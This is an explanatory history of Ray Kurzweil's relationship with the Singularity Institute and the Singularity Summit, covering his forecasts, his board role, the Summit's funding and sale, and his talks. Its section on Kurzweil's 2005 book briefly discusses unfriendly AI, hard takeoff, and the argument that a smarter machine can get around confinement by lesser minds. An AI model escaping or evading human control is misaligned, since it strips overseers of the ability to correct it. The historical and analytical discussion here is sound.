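# Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity Summit and the Singularity Institute

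## What was the Singularity Institute, and how did Kurzweil come to know it?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that set out to build machines more intelligent than people, and then turned to the problem of making such machines safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The Singularity is a predicted time when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and transforms civilisation. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writer on the subject, looked forward to it. He and the Institute had been in contact, at least through his website, since 2001, and from 2006 to 2012 he and its researchers shared the stage at the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference on the future of AI. By then the Institute's people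 saw the Singularity as a possible threat to human survival.

### Kurzweil's forecasts as they stood in 2005

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil traces his forecasting to his work as an inventor. He writes that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, so he began to model how fast electronics, memory and communications improve. He could then design for the world that would exist when a product was ready. He developed the models into books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, ended at the point where machines match human intelligence. According to Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) went past that point and surveyed the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The Singularity Is Near* followed in September 2005.

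Kurzweil's central claim, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation to build the next. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Computing went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he says the exponential growth continued through every change. In *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue he wrote to explain the book, Kurzweil (2005) puts the doubling time at about a year, which gives a factor of a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty. He thinks people miss this because the early part of an exponential curve looks flat. In the book, he illustrates this with a man who goes on holiday because lily pads cover less than one percent of his lake. Seven doublings later, they cover the whole lake.

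From this he derived dates. He estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power by 2020. He expected brain scanning to supply the software, with usable models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and a machine to then pass the Turing test around 2029. In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

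Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, from a forecasting project that MIRI later funded, reconstructs his reasoning and finds that it is largely an extrapolation from hardware, plus a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. In *The Singularity*, a talk he gave at the age of 53, Kurzweil put the capacity of ten billion human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second and expected machines to match it around 2030. Reaching a billion times that capacity by 2045 would take thirty doublings in fifteen years, or one every six months. Doubling once a year would multiply it by only about 33,000. The 2045 date therefore requires either that the doubling itself speeds up, as he claims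 in his book, or that people spend much more on computers. Choosing a billion, rather than a thousand or a trillion, as the multiple that marks the break in history is a judgement that hardware trends can't settle.

Kurzweil expected people to merge with these machines. He predicted that robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and work alongside the neurons, and that by the 2030s the nonbiological part of a person's thinking would outweigh the biological part. He therefore defined the Singularity as the point where technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. This definition is looser than the older one. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that earlier writers had meant the arrival of machine superintelligence, after which prediction breaks down. Yudkowsky eventually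 sorted the competing meanings into three schools of thought.

The Institute was most concerned with the singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion. In *Reducing long-term catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2010) credits the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The improved machines would find still more improvements to make, and would soon far surpass human intelligence. How quickly this would happen is a separate question. In a hard takeoff, machines go from human-level to far greater intelligence so fast that people have little or no time to react. A soft takeoff happens gradually, over years or decades.

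Kurzweil accepted that there would be an intelligence explosion but argued that it would start slowly. He writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that a hundred people from a shopping mall, asked to improve human intelligence, would not get very far, even if they had the design of the brain. A machine that passes the Turing test is roughly their equal, so it would not set off a runaway process either. That would eventually happen with a machine equal to a hundred trained scientists and engineers, then a thousand, then a million, each thinking much faster than a human. He placed an "era of consolidation" between these two stages, from about 2029 to the mid-2040s.

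The mall example does seem to show that human-level ability alone is not enough, but it is much weaker evidence for the length of the delay. In the same chapter, Kurzweil lists the advantages machines have over people, including the ability to share what they have learned directly and to pool their computing power. Those advantages are reasons to expect little delay between the first competent machine and the millionth. Kurzweil appears to derive the sixteen years from the hardware curve, without separately estimating how long machines would take to acquire the missing skills.

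### The founding of the Institute and its change of aim

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met on the Extropy chat list, an online forum popular with transhumanists, who hope to use technology to take human beings past their biological limits. They founded the Institute in Atlanta in July 2000, when Yudkowsky was twenty. Wikipedia's article on the Institute, as reproduced in the blog post *Yudkowsky* in November 2005, gives the date as 22 July and names only the two men. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a later and more closely referenced chronology, gives 27 July and lists Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) as a third founder.

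He had been writing about the Singularity since he was seventeen. "Coding a Transhuman AI" appeared in 1998, and "The Plan to Singularity", first called "Creating the Singularity", followed on 1 January 2000. The founders wanted to build a "seed AI", a program intelligent enough to improve its own design without help, and thought that enough money and effort could produce one within a few decades. They saw the Singularity as a goal that a good organisation could bring closer.

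It is hard to say exactly when the aim changed. According to Timelines, the mission on the Institute's tax returns from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the concern with good behaviour was there from the start, or very nearly. But Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind about how hard good behaviour would be to achieve. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to realise that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Someone who expects great intelligence to bring good values has every reason to hurry. Without that expectation, the goals have to be right before the machine starts, because a self-improving machine with the wrong goals would become more dangerous as it improved.

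Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans as it improves itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the design features and cognitive architecture that such a machine would need, and analyses how its psychology would probably differ from a human one. According to the Wikipedia article's summary of the work, an AI would have no complex tendencies except those its programmers had painstakingly put there. It would lack empathy as well as arrogance and the urge to compete.

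The Institute's projects moved in the same direction, but unevenly. In July 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language for writing a seed AI. Within a year it had quietly shelved the project, having decided that inventing a language reflected ignorance of the underlying theory. In 2004 Yudkowsky published "Collective Volition", a proposal for deriving an AI's goals from a model of what people really prefer. But in late 2005 the Institute's declared goal was still to develop a theory of Friendly AI and then implement it as software, tentatively in C++ or Java. The Institute added the word "safe" to its official mission in 2007.

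### First contacts, and Friendly AI in Kurzweil's book

On 3 May 2001, KurzweilAI.net, Kurzweil's widely read website on future technology, published "What is Friendly AI?", a short paper from the Institute. This is the earliest documented link between Kurzweil and the Institute. The timing helped the Institute, which had begun accepting donations only on 8 April and did not release the full *Creating Friendly AI* until June. According to the Wikipedia article, the republication drew more attention to the Institute.

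According to that article, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot* also contributed to the Institute's early growth, because these popular books made human-level AI within a few decades look feasible and so helped the Institute find support. The article gives no figures, and nobody appears to have counted the donors the books brought in. But the claim is plausible, because the Institute existed mainly online and relied on gifts from transhumanists and futurists, who were likely to have read both books. Dozens of its donors and supporters lived in or near Silicon Valley, and the Institute moved there from Atlanta in February 2005. Kurzweil had joined its advisory board by then.

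*The Singularity Is Near* came out seven months after the move, and Friendly AI appears in its eighth chapter, on the dangers of new technology. Kurzweil describes a sequence in which each new technology guards against the one before. He says nanobots (microscopic robots) will defeat engineered viruses, and strong AI, meaning AI at or above the human level, will defeat rogue nanobots. The sequence ends there, because he calls "unfriendly" AI "an even more compelling existential risk", a risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. In the dialogue of the same year, his imaginary questioner asks what will protect people from a pathological AI, and Kurzweil answers that a more intelligent AI will. The questioner says this reminds him of the story in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on down, and Kurzweil refers him to chapter 8.

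Kurzweil discusses Yudkowsky by name twice there. He first mentions proposals to steer development toward what Yudkowsky calls "friendly AI". He judges them "useful for discussion" but adds that it is infeasible today to find strategies that will absolutely ensure that future AI embodies human ethics and values. The second passage, under the heading "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI", is more respectful. Kurzweil writes that Yudkowsky has "extensively analyzed" the architectures and ethical rules that might keep an AI friendly once it can modify its own design. He reports Yudkowsky's argument that, because nobody can recall a self-improving AI, its makers have to "get it right the first time", and the initial design must contain "zero nonrecoverable errors".

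Kurzweil does not try to meet that requirement. He says there will be no absolute protection against strong AI, and that the best available course is an open free market in which technology advances by small steps and each step has to win acceptance from buyers. He expects AI to arise from many separate efforts and end up inside human bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us." His closing programme of defences recommends fostering liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, so that the machines will inherit them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he concedes. His whole answer depends on his forecasts. A market can correct a bad product only if there is time between one version and the next, and AI can be "us" only if the merger happens before machines surpass humans. Both conditions might hold in a soft takeoff, but neither would in a hard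 one, and Kurzweil would then have no way to meet Yudkowsky's requirement.

Some early reviewers thought Kurzweil had passed over AI risk too quickly. The Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) called his attitude complacent and saw little sign in his suggestions that he had thought much about the problem. The reviewer also noticed a footnote mentioning Yudkowsky's guidelines on Friendly AI, which the Institute had published in June 2001. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, liked the book but complained in more detail that Kurzweil describes the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and the defences against them, at length and does nothing comparable for AI. Hibbard answers Kurzweil's assurance that AI "will be us" by asking, "But which of us?", since the wealthy and powerful would have it first. He points out that nuclear weapons are also built and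 controlled by "us", and that few people would leave those to the market. Kurzweil had just argued in *The New York Times*, with the computer scientist Bill Joy, against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

Hibbard's best point concerns Kurzweil's reason for doubting any purely technical safeguard. Kurzweil argued that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. This is a good argument against relying on confining a machine, but it doesn't apply to a machine designed not to want to escape. Hibbard recommended such a design, and Yudkowsky had been trying to work one out since 2001. Kurzweil's other doubt was harder to answer, because he was right that nobody in 2005 knew how to guarantee such a design.

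## Did Kurzweil found the Singularity Summit, and what was his position at the Institute?

By the spring of 2006, Kurzweil had been an adviser to the Institute for more than a year. That May, he and its researchers appeared at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. Later accounts often call him a founder of the Summit. He lent the event his name and website and gave a keynote speech, which may make him a founder in a loose sense, but other people seem to have organised it.

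### Who started the Summit

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, passed on a press release in which Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program and the Singularity Institute announced a free one-day event for 13 May. The Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relationship between people and computers, was the host. It had six co-sponsors:

- the Institute
- Kurzweil's site, KurzweilAI.net
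- Clarium Capital Management, the hedge fund of the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel
- the biotechnology company United Therapeutics
- MINE, a design studio
- the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group

Kurzweil was the keynote speaker. Thiel and Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, moderated. The press contacts were Emerson, Symbolic Systems Program associate director Todd Davies, and a publicist.

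Earlier that April, a blog on life extension had called the Institute the principal driving force behind the event, and Emerson wrote in to correct it. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* records that he called the description "partially accurate" but insisted that the summit was a Stanford event, which the Symbolic Systems Program was organising and the Institute was only co-sponsoring. He may have had a motive for stressing Stanford's part, since a university host made an unusual subject look more respectable, but he was also one of the few people in a position to know.

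Still, Emerson probably did much of the work himself. According to *Yudkowsky*, the 2005 copy of Wikipedia's article on the Institute, he had already helped to organise the first Accelerating Change Conference, part of a yearly series of futurist meetings at Stanford. He worked on it with John Smart, who later spoke at the Summit. *Timelines* lists the start of the Summit among the Institute's activities under Emerson's leadership.

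Later sources disagree about who founded the Summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel, while Wikipedia's article on the conference names Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel. When Singularity University (2012), an education company that Kurzweil had co-founded, bought the Summit, it credited the Institute in the opening paragraph of its press release and Kurzweil and Thiel in a later one. Kurzweil was the company's chancellor, but the credit to him and Thiel predates the sale. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong contributor who went through the Institute's tax returns, had already written in *SIAI – An Examination* (2011) that the Institute founded the Summit "in cooperation with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel", citing the Summit's own website.

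Apart from the organisers, Thiel has the best-documented claim to be a founder of anyone on these lists. He moderated, his fund co-sponsored, and he had just matched $100,000 of donations to the Institute, which had earmarked some of the money for the Summit. Yudkowsky gave a talk and spread the word. He may also have helped to bring in Thiel. Emerson told Fight Aging! that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. That would have helped the Institute, but it would be only an indirect contribution to founding the Summit.

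Kurzweil's documented contributions to the summit were the keynote, a follow-up session, a long quotation in the press release and co-sponsorship by KurzweilAI.net. The site had more than 600 articles and a free daily newsletter, so its backing probably brought in an audience. It is unclear whether it also brought money. Nothing published at the time indicates that Kurzweil suggested the summit to Emerson, though he could have done so privately as one of the Institute's advisers.

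The word "founder" is also hard to apply because nobody had announced a series in April 2006. The press release was for a single event, the Singularity Summit at Stanford. It became an annual conference because the Institute organised another in San Francisco in September 2007, with Emerson as chair. If founding means organising, Davies and Emerson have the best claim to having founded the 2006 event, and the Institute founded the series. Kurzweil and Thiel were founding sponsors, and Kurzweil was also the main attraction.

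### Adviser, then director

The Institute set up its advisory board on 14 October 2004, with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Nanotech Institute as the first members. Kurzweil joined before the end of that year, as did Aubrey de Grey, who works on the biology of ageing. Thiel joined on 13 February 2006. These advisers lend their names and answer occasional questions. At some point, apparently without realizing it, Kurzweil also became one of the directors, who are legally responsible for the nonprofit.

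The earliest dated evidence is the *Master Document*, a rough internal draft of 9 January 2008. It lists five directors: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins, Emerson, Kurzweil and Michael Raimondi. A separate list of advisers includes Thiel and Bostrom but not Kurzweil. Much of the draft is placeholder text, but its author presumably knew who was supposed to be on the board. In *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of the various "Singularity" organisations, JoshuaFox (2013) puts Kurzweil's service in the years up to 2010. He says in the comments that he took the dates 2007 to 2010 from Wikipedia, and that he vaguely remembers seeing Kurzweil on a list of board members as early as 2007.

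By 2009 the Institute was presenting Kurzweil as a director. A blogger at Weird Things (2009) had described the Summit as the work of one of Kurzweil's organisations, and Michael Vassar, who had become the Institute's president that February, wrote to say that this was wrong. The blogger replied that the Institute's team page listed Kurzweil as a director, with his photograph and biography directly under Vassar's, and that Kurzweil and Thiel were prominent in the Summit's advertising. Vassar was right that the Institute did not belong to Kurzweil, but an outsider who read its website had good reason to think that he helped to run it.

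He does not seem to have done so. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director in November 2011, commented under JoshuaFox's post that Kurzweil had attended at most one board meeting. He wrote that, judging from the minutes, Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and Kurzweil "didn't know he was on the Board" for most of his time there. Muehlhauser added that this had happened before he arrived and that he had no first-hand knowledge of it. His account is still the best available, because he had read the minutes and had no reason to make up a story that is a little embarrassing for the Institute.

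The end of Kurzweil's term is harder to date than the beginning. *Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article from 21 October 2010, calls him "one of its directors", as does the April 2011 version of Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute*. Yet eight days after the first copy, Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, called Kurzweil an "Advisor". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been the Institute's director of research and was still one of its advisers, is a more reliable source than Wikipedia, whose only reference for the directorship in 2011 was an article titled "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot". Kurzweil had therefore probably left the board by the autumn of 2010, although a passing remark in brackets is thin evidence for a date. The Institute's website was little help, because in August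 2011 the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) still included listing the board members there as a future task.

The Institute's tax returns should show when Kurzweil was a director, since American nonprofits name their directors on the annual Form 990. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* offers the returns for 2001 to 2009 for download, but its extracted lists of names begin only with 2014. Reinhart studied the finances in the returns for 2002 to 2009 and did not report who sat on the board. Until someone publishes the names for each year, Kurzweil's time on the board can only be dated to about 2007 to about 2010.

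There is no sign that Kurzweil gave the Institute much money. The large donors Reinhart lists for 2007 are Thiel ($125,000), Robert F. Zahra Jr ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). His list is not exhaustive and leaves out gifts under $5,000, so Kurzweil may have given a smaller amount. He probably did not shape many board decisions either, since he almost never attended its meetings. The Institute used him mainly as a public figure. To promote the 2009 Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) quoted him calling the event "the premier conference on the Singularity" and saying that it got better every year.

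### How the Institute paid for it

Entry to the 2006 Summit was free, and about 1,300 people came. Part of the Summit's funding came from a drive that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, in which Thiel matched up to $100,000 in donations. According to Wikipedia, the drive raised $200,000, and its stated purposes were the Summit, more full-time staff and another research fellow. How the Institute divided the money among them is not known.

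Thiel continued to give. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. His $200,000 share would be more than the $125,000 Reinhart found for that year, but both figures could be right if other donors did not give enough to use the full match, or if Thiel paid some of it in a different tax year. Reinhart's figure is safer because it comes from the tax returns.

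The Institute ran the 2007 Summit on its own account and sold tickets. Reinhart writes that entry was free until 2008, but this looks like a mistake. The Singularity Institute's *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007) announced the event with a price of $50 in the subject line. Reinhart's own reading of the tax returns also points to ticket sales that year, since he found that the Institute first received income from its programmes in 2007 and that all such income came from the Summit.

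He puts the cost of the 2007 event at $101,577, about a quarter of the $391,000 the Institute planned to spend in its draft budget of the following January. MIRI gives the usual attendance as over 800. At $50 a ticket, that would have brought in a little over $40,000, so donors or sponsors must have paid for a large part of the conference.

Prices then rose steeply. By 2009, when the Summit moved to New York, registration was $399 for both days. Vassar pointed out that this included meals other than dinner, and that visitors got 20 percent off for each paying friend they referred, so five referrals got them in free. The Institute also put recordings of the talks online for free. The dates and places in the table come from Wikipedia, Timelines and doc.surf's *singularity summit*. The income for the last three years is the programme income that ProPublica gives for the whole Institute, presumably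 mostly from the Summit.

| Summit | Place | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford Memorial Auditorium | Free entry |
| 8–9 September 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | $50 to attend; cost $101,577 |
| 25 October 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | Registration fees and sponsorship |
| 3–4 October 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York | $399 for both days, before referral discounts |
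| 14–15 August 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | Income $158,891; first surplus |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Income $282,134 |
| 13–14 October 2012 | Nob Hill Masonic Center, San Francisco | Income $295,086 |

The surplus of 2010 was small. In February 2011, the Institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive", according to his interview notes (Karnofsky, 2011). Six months later, the Institute's strategic plan described the Summit as "beginning to yield a profit", with about 1,000 people attending. Thiel mattered far more to the budget. The staff told Karnofsky that Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year, more than the Institute's entire programme income for 2010 before costs.

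Amy Willey probably deserves much of the credit for making the Summit profitable. She joined the Institute as an intern in September 2009 and two months later uncovered the theft of $118,803 by two former employees, more than the entire 2007 conference had cost. By April 2010 she was chief operating officer, and she produced the last three Summits.

### The sale of December 2012

The buyer was Singularity University, a company with a confusingly similar name. It dates from 20 September 2008, and NASA (2009), which leased it premises at the Ames Research Center in California, lists Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis among the founders. NASA first listed the centre's director, Pete Worden, as a founder too, then clarified that he had hosted the founding conference and offered some input. The company ran a nine-week course for graduate students and shorter ones for executives,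 across ten fields from nanotechnology to finance. Singularity University's *Ray Kurzweil* lists him as co-founder, chancellor and board member.

The two organisations had no formal connection, as Goertzel felt he had to explain to his readers in 2010. Kurzweil was attached to both, and Goertzel was an adviser to both. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web domain singularity.org. The Institute would take a new name and continue to co-produce the conference in some later years. Kurzweil was an officer of Singularity University, but the announcement does not quote him, and it is unclear whether he had any part in the deal. Rob Nail, the chief executive, spoke for Singularity University, and Muehlhauser spoke for the Institute.

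Singularity University wanted a bigger Summit, built around the subjects it already taught. Muehlhauser was more concerned with moving the Institute into research. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote that it had spent twelve years largely on building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. He called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He also said in the joint announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that a change of name would stop people from confusing the two organisations.

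The Institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", separate from its running costs. Neither side announced the price. ProPublica lists income from "sales of assets" of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after two years with none. The timing fits a payment in two parts, totalling about $700,000. But the entries are not itemised, and the category must cover other assets too, because it shows a loss of $129,329 in 2014, when the Institute had no more conferences to sell. Even half of the $700,000 would have been a large sum for an organisation that ended 2011 with net assets of $430,443.

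The Institute moved its main site to singularity.org in June 2012. JoshuaFox recalled that before then he kept typing siai.org by mistake and reaching the Self Insurance Association of Illinois. The Institute took the name MIRI on 30 January 2013 and opened a new website at intelligence.org in February. For some months singularity.org redirected visitors to the new site, but by 4 August 2013 Singularity University was running singularity.org.

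The Summit did not survive in its old form. MIRI's page still describes it as an annual event that the two organisations produce together, but lists no talks after 2012. Timelines reports that Singularity University did not continue the original tradition. It also says that EA Global shares some of the Summit's characteristics. EA Global is the conference series of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Willey, by then Amy Willey Labenz, organised EA Global in some years.

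## What did Kurzweil say at the Summits from 2006 to 2012?

Kurzweil appeared at all seven Summits, and MIRI lists ten sessions with him on the programme. Where a record of his words survives, he made much the same case as in *The Singularity Is Near*, including the prediction that machines would match human intelligence by about 2029, while the objections to it varied more.

### 2006: twenty thousand years of progress

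Kurzweil's keynote at Stanford was titled "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?" He had answered that question in his book the year before, in favour of a slow start. People who wrote about the speech mostly focused on how much change he expected. CNNMoney's *Readying a radical business plan* quotes him telling a packed auditorium that the 21st century would bring "more like 20,000 years of progress at today's rate". He said that technology would reverse ageing and illness, stop pollution and solve hunger and poverty, and that nanotechnology would eventually make even death solvable. He expected nanotechnology to take over manufacturing in the 2020s, and people to start uploading their brains into computers shortly afterwards.

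Kurzweil had used the figure of 20,000 years since his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", and it is easy to reproduce. Suppose the rate of progress doubles every decade, and take as the unit one year of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade counts at the rate it has reached by its end, the century comes to

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Counting each decade at its starting rate instead gives 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512) = 10,230 years, exactly half as many. A smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800. Kurzweil's number is at the high end, but it is the right order of magnitude if the doubling time is correct.

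The total depends far more on the doubling time than on the method of counting. With smooth growth, the century would contain about 2,200 years of progress if the rate doubled every 15 years, and about 900 if it doubled every 20. In the sum that produces 20,460 years, the 2090s contribute 10,240, while the period up to 2050 contributes 620. Almost all of the promised progress would therefore come after 2045, the date Kurzweil gave for the Singularity, so the first few decades can do little to confirm or refute the figure.

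It also assumes that progress is a single quantity with a rate that can double. Computing has a natural measure, calculations per second per dollar, and Kurzweil had many graphs of it. Nobody has a comparable unit for progress in general, so it is hard to say what evidence would lead a historian in 2100 to conclude that the century had contained only 5,000 years of progress.

Kurzweil's argument about machine intelligence was more concrete. Following the book, he argued that brain scanning, faster computers and better software would together produce a machine that could think like a person. Dick Lepre, who attended and wrote about the day on Daily Kos, an American political site, noted that Kurzweil expected existing silicon technology to be enough, without computers built from molecules. In Lepre's simplified version, the machine would think more than a billion times faster than a person.

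According to Lepre, most speakers who accepted this were more cautious about the dates. Kurzweil answered them with the example of the Human Genome Project. As Lepre remembered it, though he warned that the numbers might be slightly off, the project was supposed to take 15 years and was one percent finished at the halfway point, but the other 99 percent took only five more years. The arithmetic works, because getting from one percent to 100 takes fewer than seven doublings, and five years is enough for that if the finished share doubles every nine months.

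But the human genome is a string of about three billion letters, so everyone involved knew what one percent of it was. Nobody in 2006 could say whether neuroscientists had understood one percent of the brain or a tenth of that, or whether such understanding could sensibly be measured in percentages. The analogy does show that a slow start is poor evidence of a late finish, but it can't be used to predict when the work will finish.

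Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke second, in a talk titled "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". The investor Steve Jurvetson, who attended, wrote in *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006) that Hofstadter used original cartoons to refute Kurzweil's prediction about uploading. Another audience member, in a blog post two months later titled *Is the singularity near?*, thought Hofstadter's best point was that the whole subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

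Kurzweil came closest to replying with the genome analogy, which addresses the timing but doesn't make the claims any more exact. Hofstadter's complaint seems fair, particularly about the 20,000-year figure, which looks like a measurement but isn't based on anything measurable.

The same blogger thought Kurzweil might well have been the most rigorous thinker on the stage apart from Sebastian Thrun, whose robot car had just won a race across the desert, but found not much "science" in the ideas so far. The blogger had also hoped to hear something concrete about extending life in the near future, but didn't. Lepre was more impressed by Kurzweil than by the other people in the room. He had not expected so many of the speakers, and so much of the audience, to fear that the future Kurzweil predicted would end in disaster.

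### 2007 and 2008: is anything but computing accelerating?

In September 2007 Kurzweil took part by video link in a dialogue with Yudkowsky, Christine Peterson and James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported Kurzweil's forecasts that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate a human brain, and that AI would exist before 2030. The first was close to the date of 2020 given in his book. Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., made a bolder forecast at the same Summit, that AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five.

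The best objection that year came from Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Norvig began with old forecasts that had gone wrong. In a 1986 novel set some 1,500 years in the future, Arthur C. Clarke imagined a library of a few billion pages that one user at a time could search, with an answer in tens of seconds. Twenty years later, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second. This example helps Kurzweil, if anything, because Clarke had been far too timid. Norvig's next point did not help him. World output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century with no sign of speeding up, and average life expectancy showed no acceleration either. (The 1.6 percent must be output per person, since total output grew nearly twice as fast.)

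Kurzweil replied that his projections of accelerating progress were generally about information technology. He added that most products can do vastly more than earlier ones, and that GDP misses these improvements in quality. Bailey thought this was an excellent point and illustrated it with computer prices. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a new iMac cost $1,149 in 2007.

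Kurzweil's reply is weaker than Bailey allowed. American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s, so the official figures already include some of the gain. Norvig was also talking about acceleration. If GDP has always missed some improvement in quality, the true growth rate is higher than the official one, but it rises over time only if the missing part keeps getting bigger. That may be happening, but Kurzweil would have to show it. The argument about GDP also doesn't apply to life expectancy, which isn't calculated from prices.

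Limiting the claim to information technology makes it much easier to defend, but Kurzweil had promised much more in his 2006 keynote, including an end to hunger, poverty and ageing, and 20,000 years of progress across the board. To support those promises, he needed some reason to think that the rest of the world would start to advance as fast as computing.

He offered one in San Jose in October 2008. KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) had announced a keynote that would update the predictions in his book, and MIRI lists the talk as "Exponential progress in information technologies". He also debated the science journalist John Horgan, the author of *The End of Science*, with Glenn Zorpette as moderator. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, recorded Horgan's list of fields where progress had been flat:

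- nuclear fusion
- the effort to end infectious diseases
- Richard Nixon's "war on cancer"
- gene therapy
- the treatment of mental illness

Horgan also accused believers in the Singularity of "rhetoric that is more appropriate to religion than science", which he thought could damage science at a time when it needed public support.

Kurzweil agreed that not every technology progresses exponentially. He said that those that turn into information sciences do, and that medicine was now turning into one. As evidence, he showed graphs from his book, which had tended to stop around 2002, updated to 2007. Wood, who had sometimes found him prone to overstatement, thought that he spoke this time "with clarity and restraint" and backed up his claims. Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2008* (Modha, 2008) that he also enjoyed the Zorpette discussion, though his highlight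 was a conversation with the novelist Vernor Vinge. Modha had told the Summit that he expected to simulate a whole human brain at full speed by 2018, so he was easier to convince than Horgan.

Kurzweil deserves some credit for the extended graphs. The new points, from the five years after he drew his curves, fell where he had said they would. Few forecasters show an audience that much. But the graphs measured inputs, such as the price of computing, and Horgan's list consisted of results. Cheaper computing can speed up medical research without making cancer patients live longer, if the difficulty lies in the biology or in the length of clinical trials.

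The claim also has a logical problem, because Kurzweil can say that a field has become an information science if it speeds up and that it hasn't yet if it stays flat. Proving him wrong would require a way to tell which fields have made the change without looking at how fast they are improving. He may have had such a test in mind, perhaps the share of work that researchers do on computers, but Wood's account of the debate doesn't include one.

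### 2009: answering the critics

Kurzweil spoke on both days of the October 2009 Summit in New York. The New Atlantis (2009), an American journal of technology and society, had a blogger in the audience who was sceptical of the whole enterprise. On the first day, the host introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there, and a few people tried unsuccessfully to start a standing ovation. MIRI lists a talk on "the ubiquity and predictability of the exponential growth of information technology", but Kurzweil told the audience he would respond to the other speakers instead of giving a formal talk.

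He said that a machine could pass the Turing test without quantum computing and that he doubted quantum effects played any part in brain processes, though he left open whether consciousness might need them. He spent longest on the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software in enough detail that the copy works like the original. Kurzweil said engineers would come to understand intelligence by studying the copy, and that nobody was proposing to make one and stop there. The blogger reasonably asked why a copy of the lowest level should reveal how the higher levels work. A perfect copy would be far easier to experiment on than a living brain, but at first we would understand it no better.

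Kurzweil ran twenty minutes over, while every other speaker that day kept to time. The New Atlantis called his remarks "boilerplate" in its summary and judged Chalmers's talk by far the best of the day.

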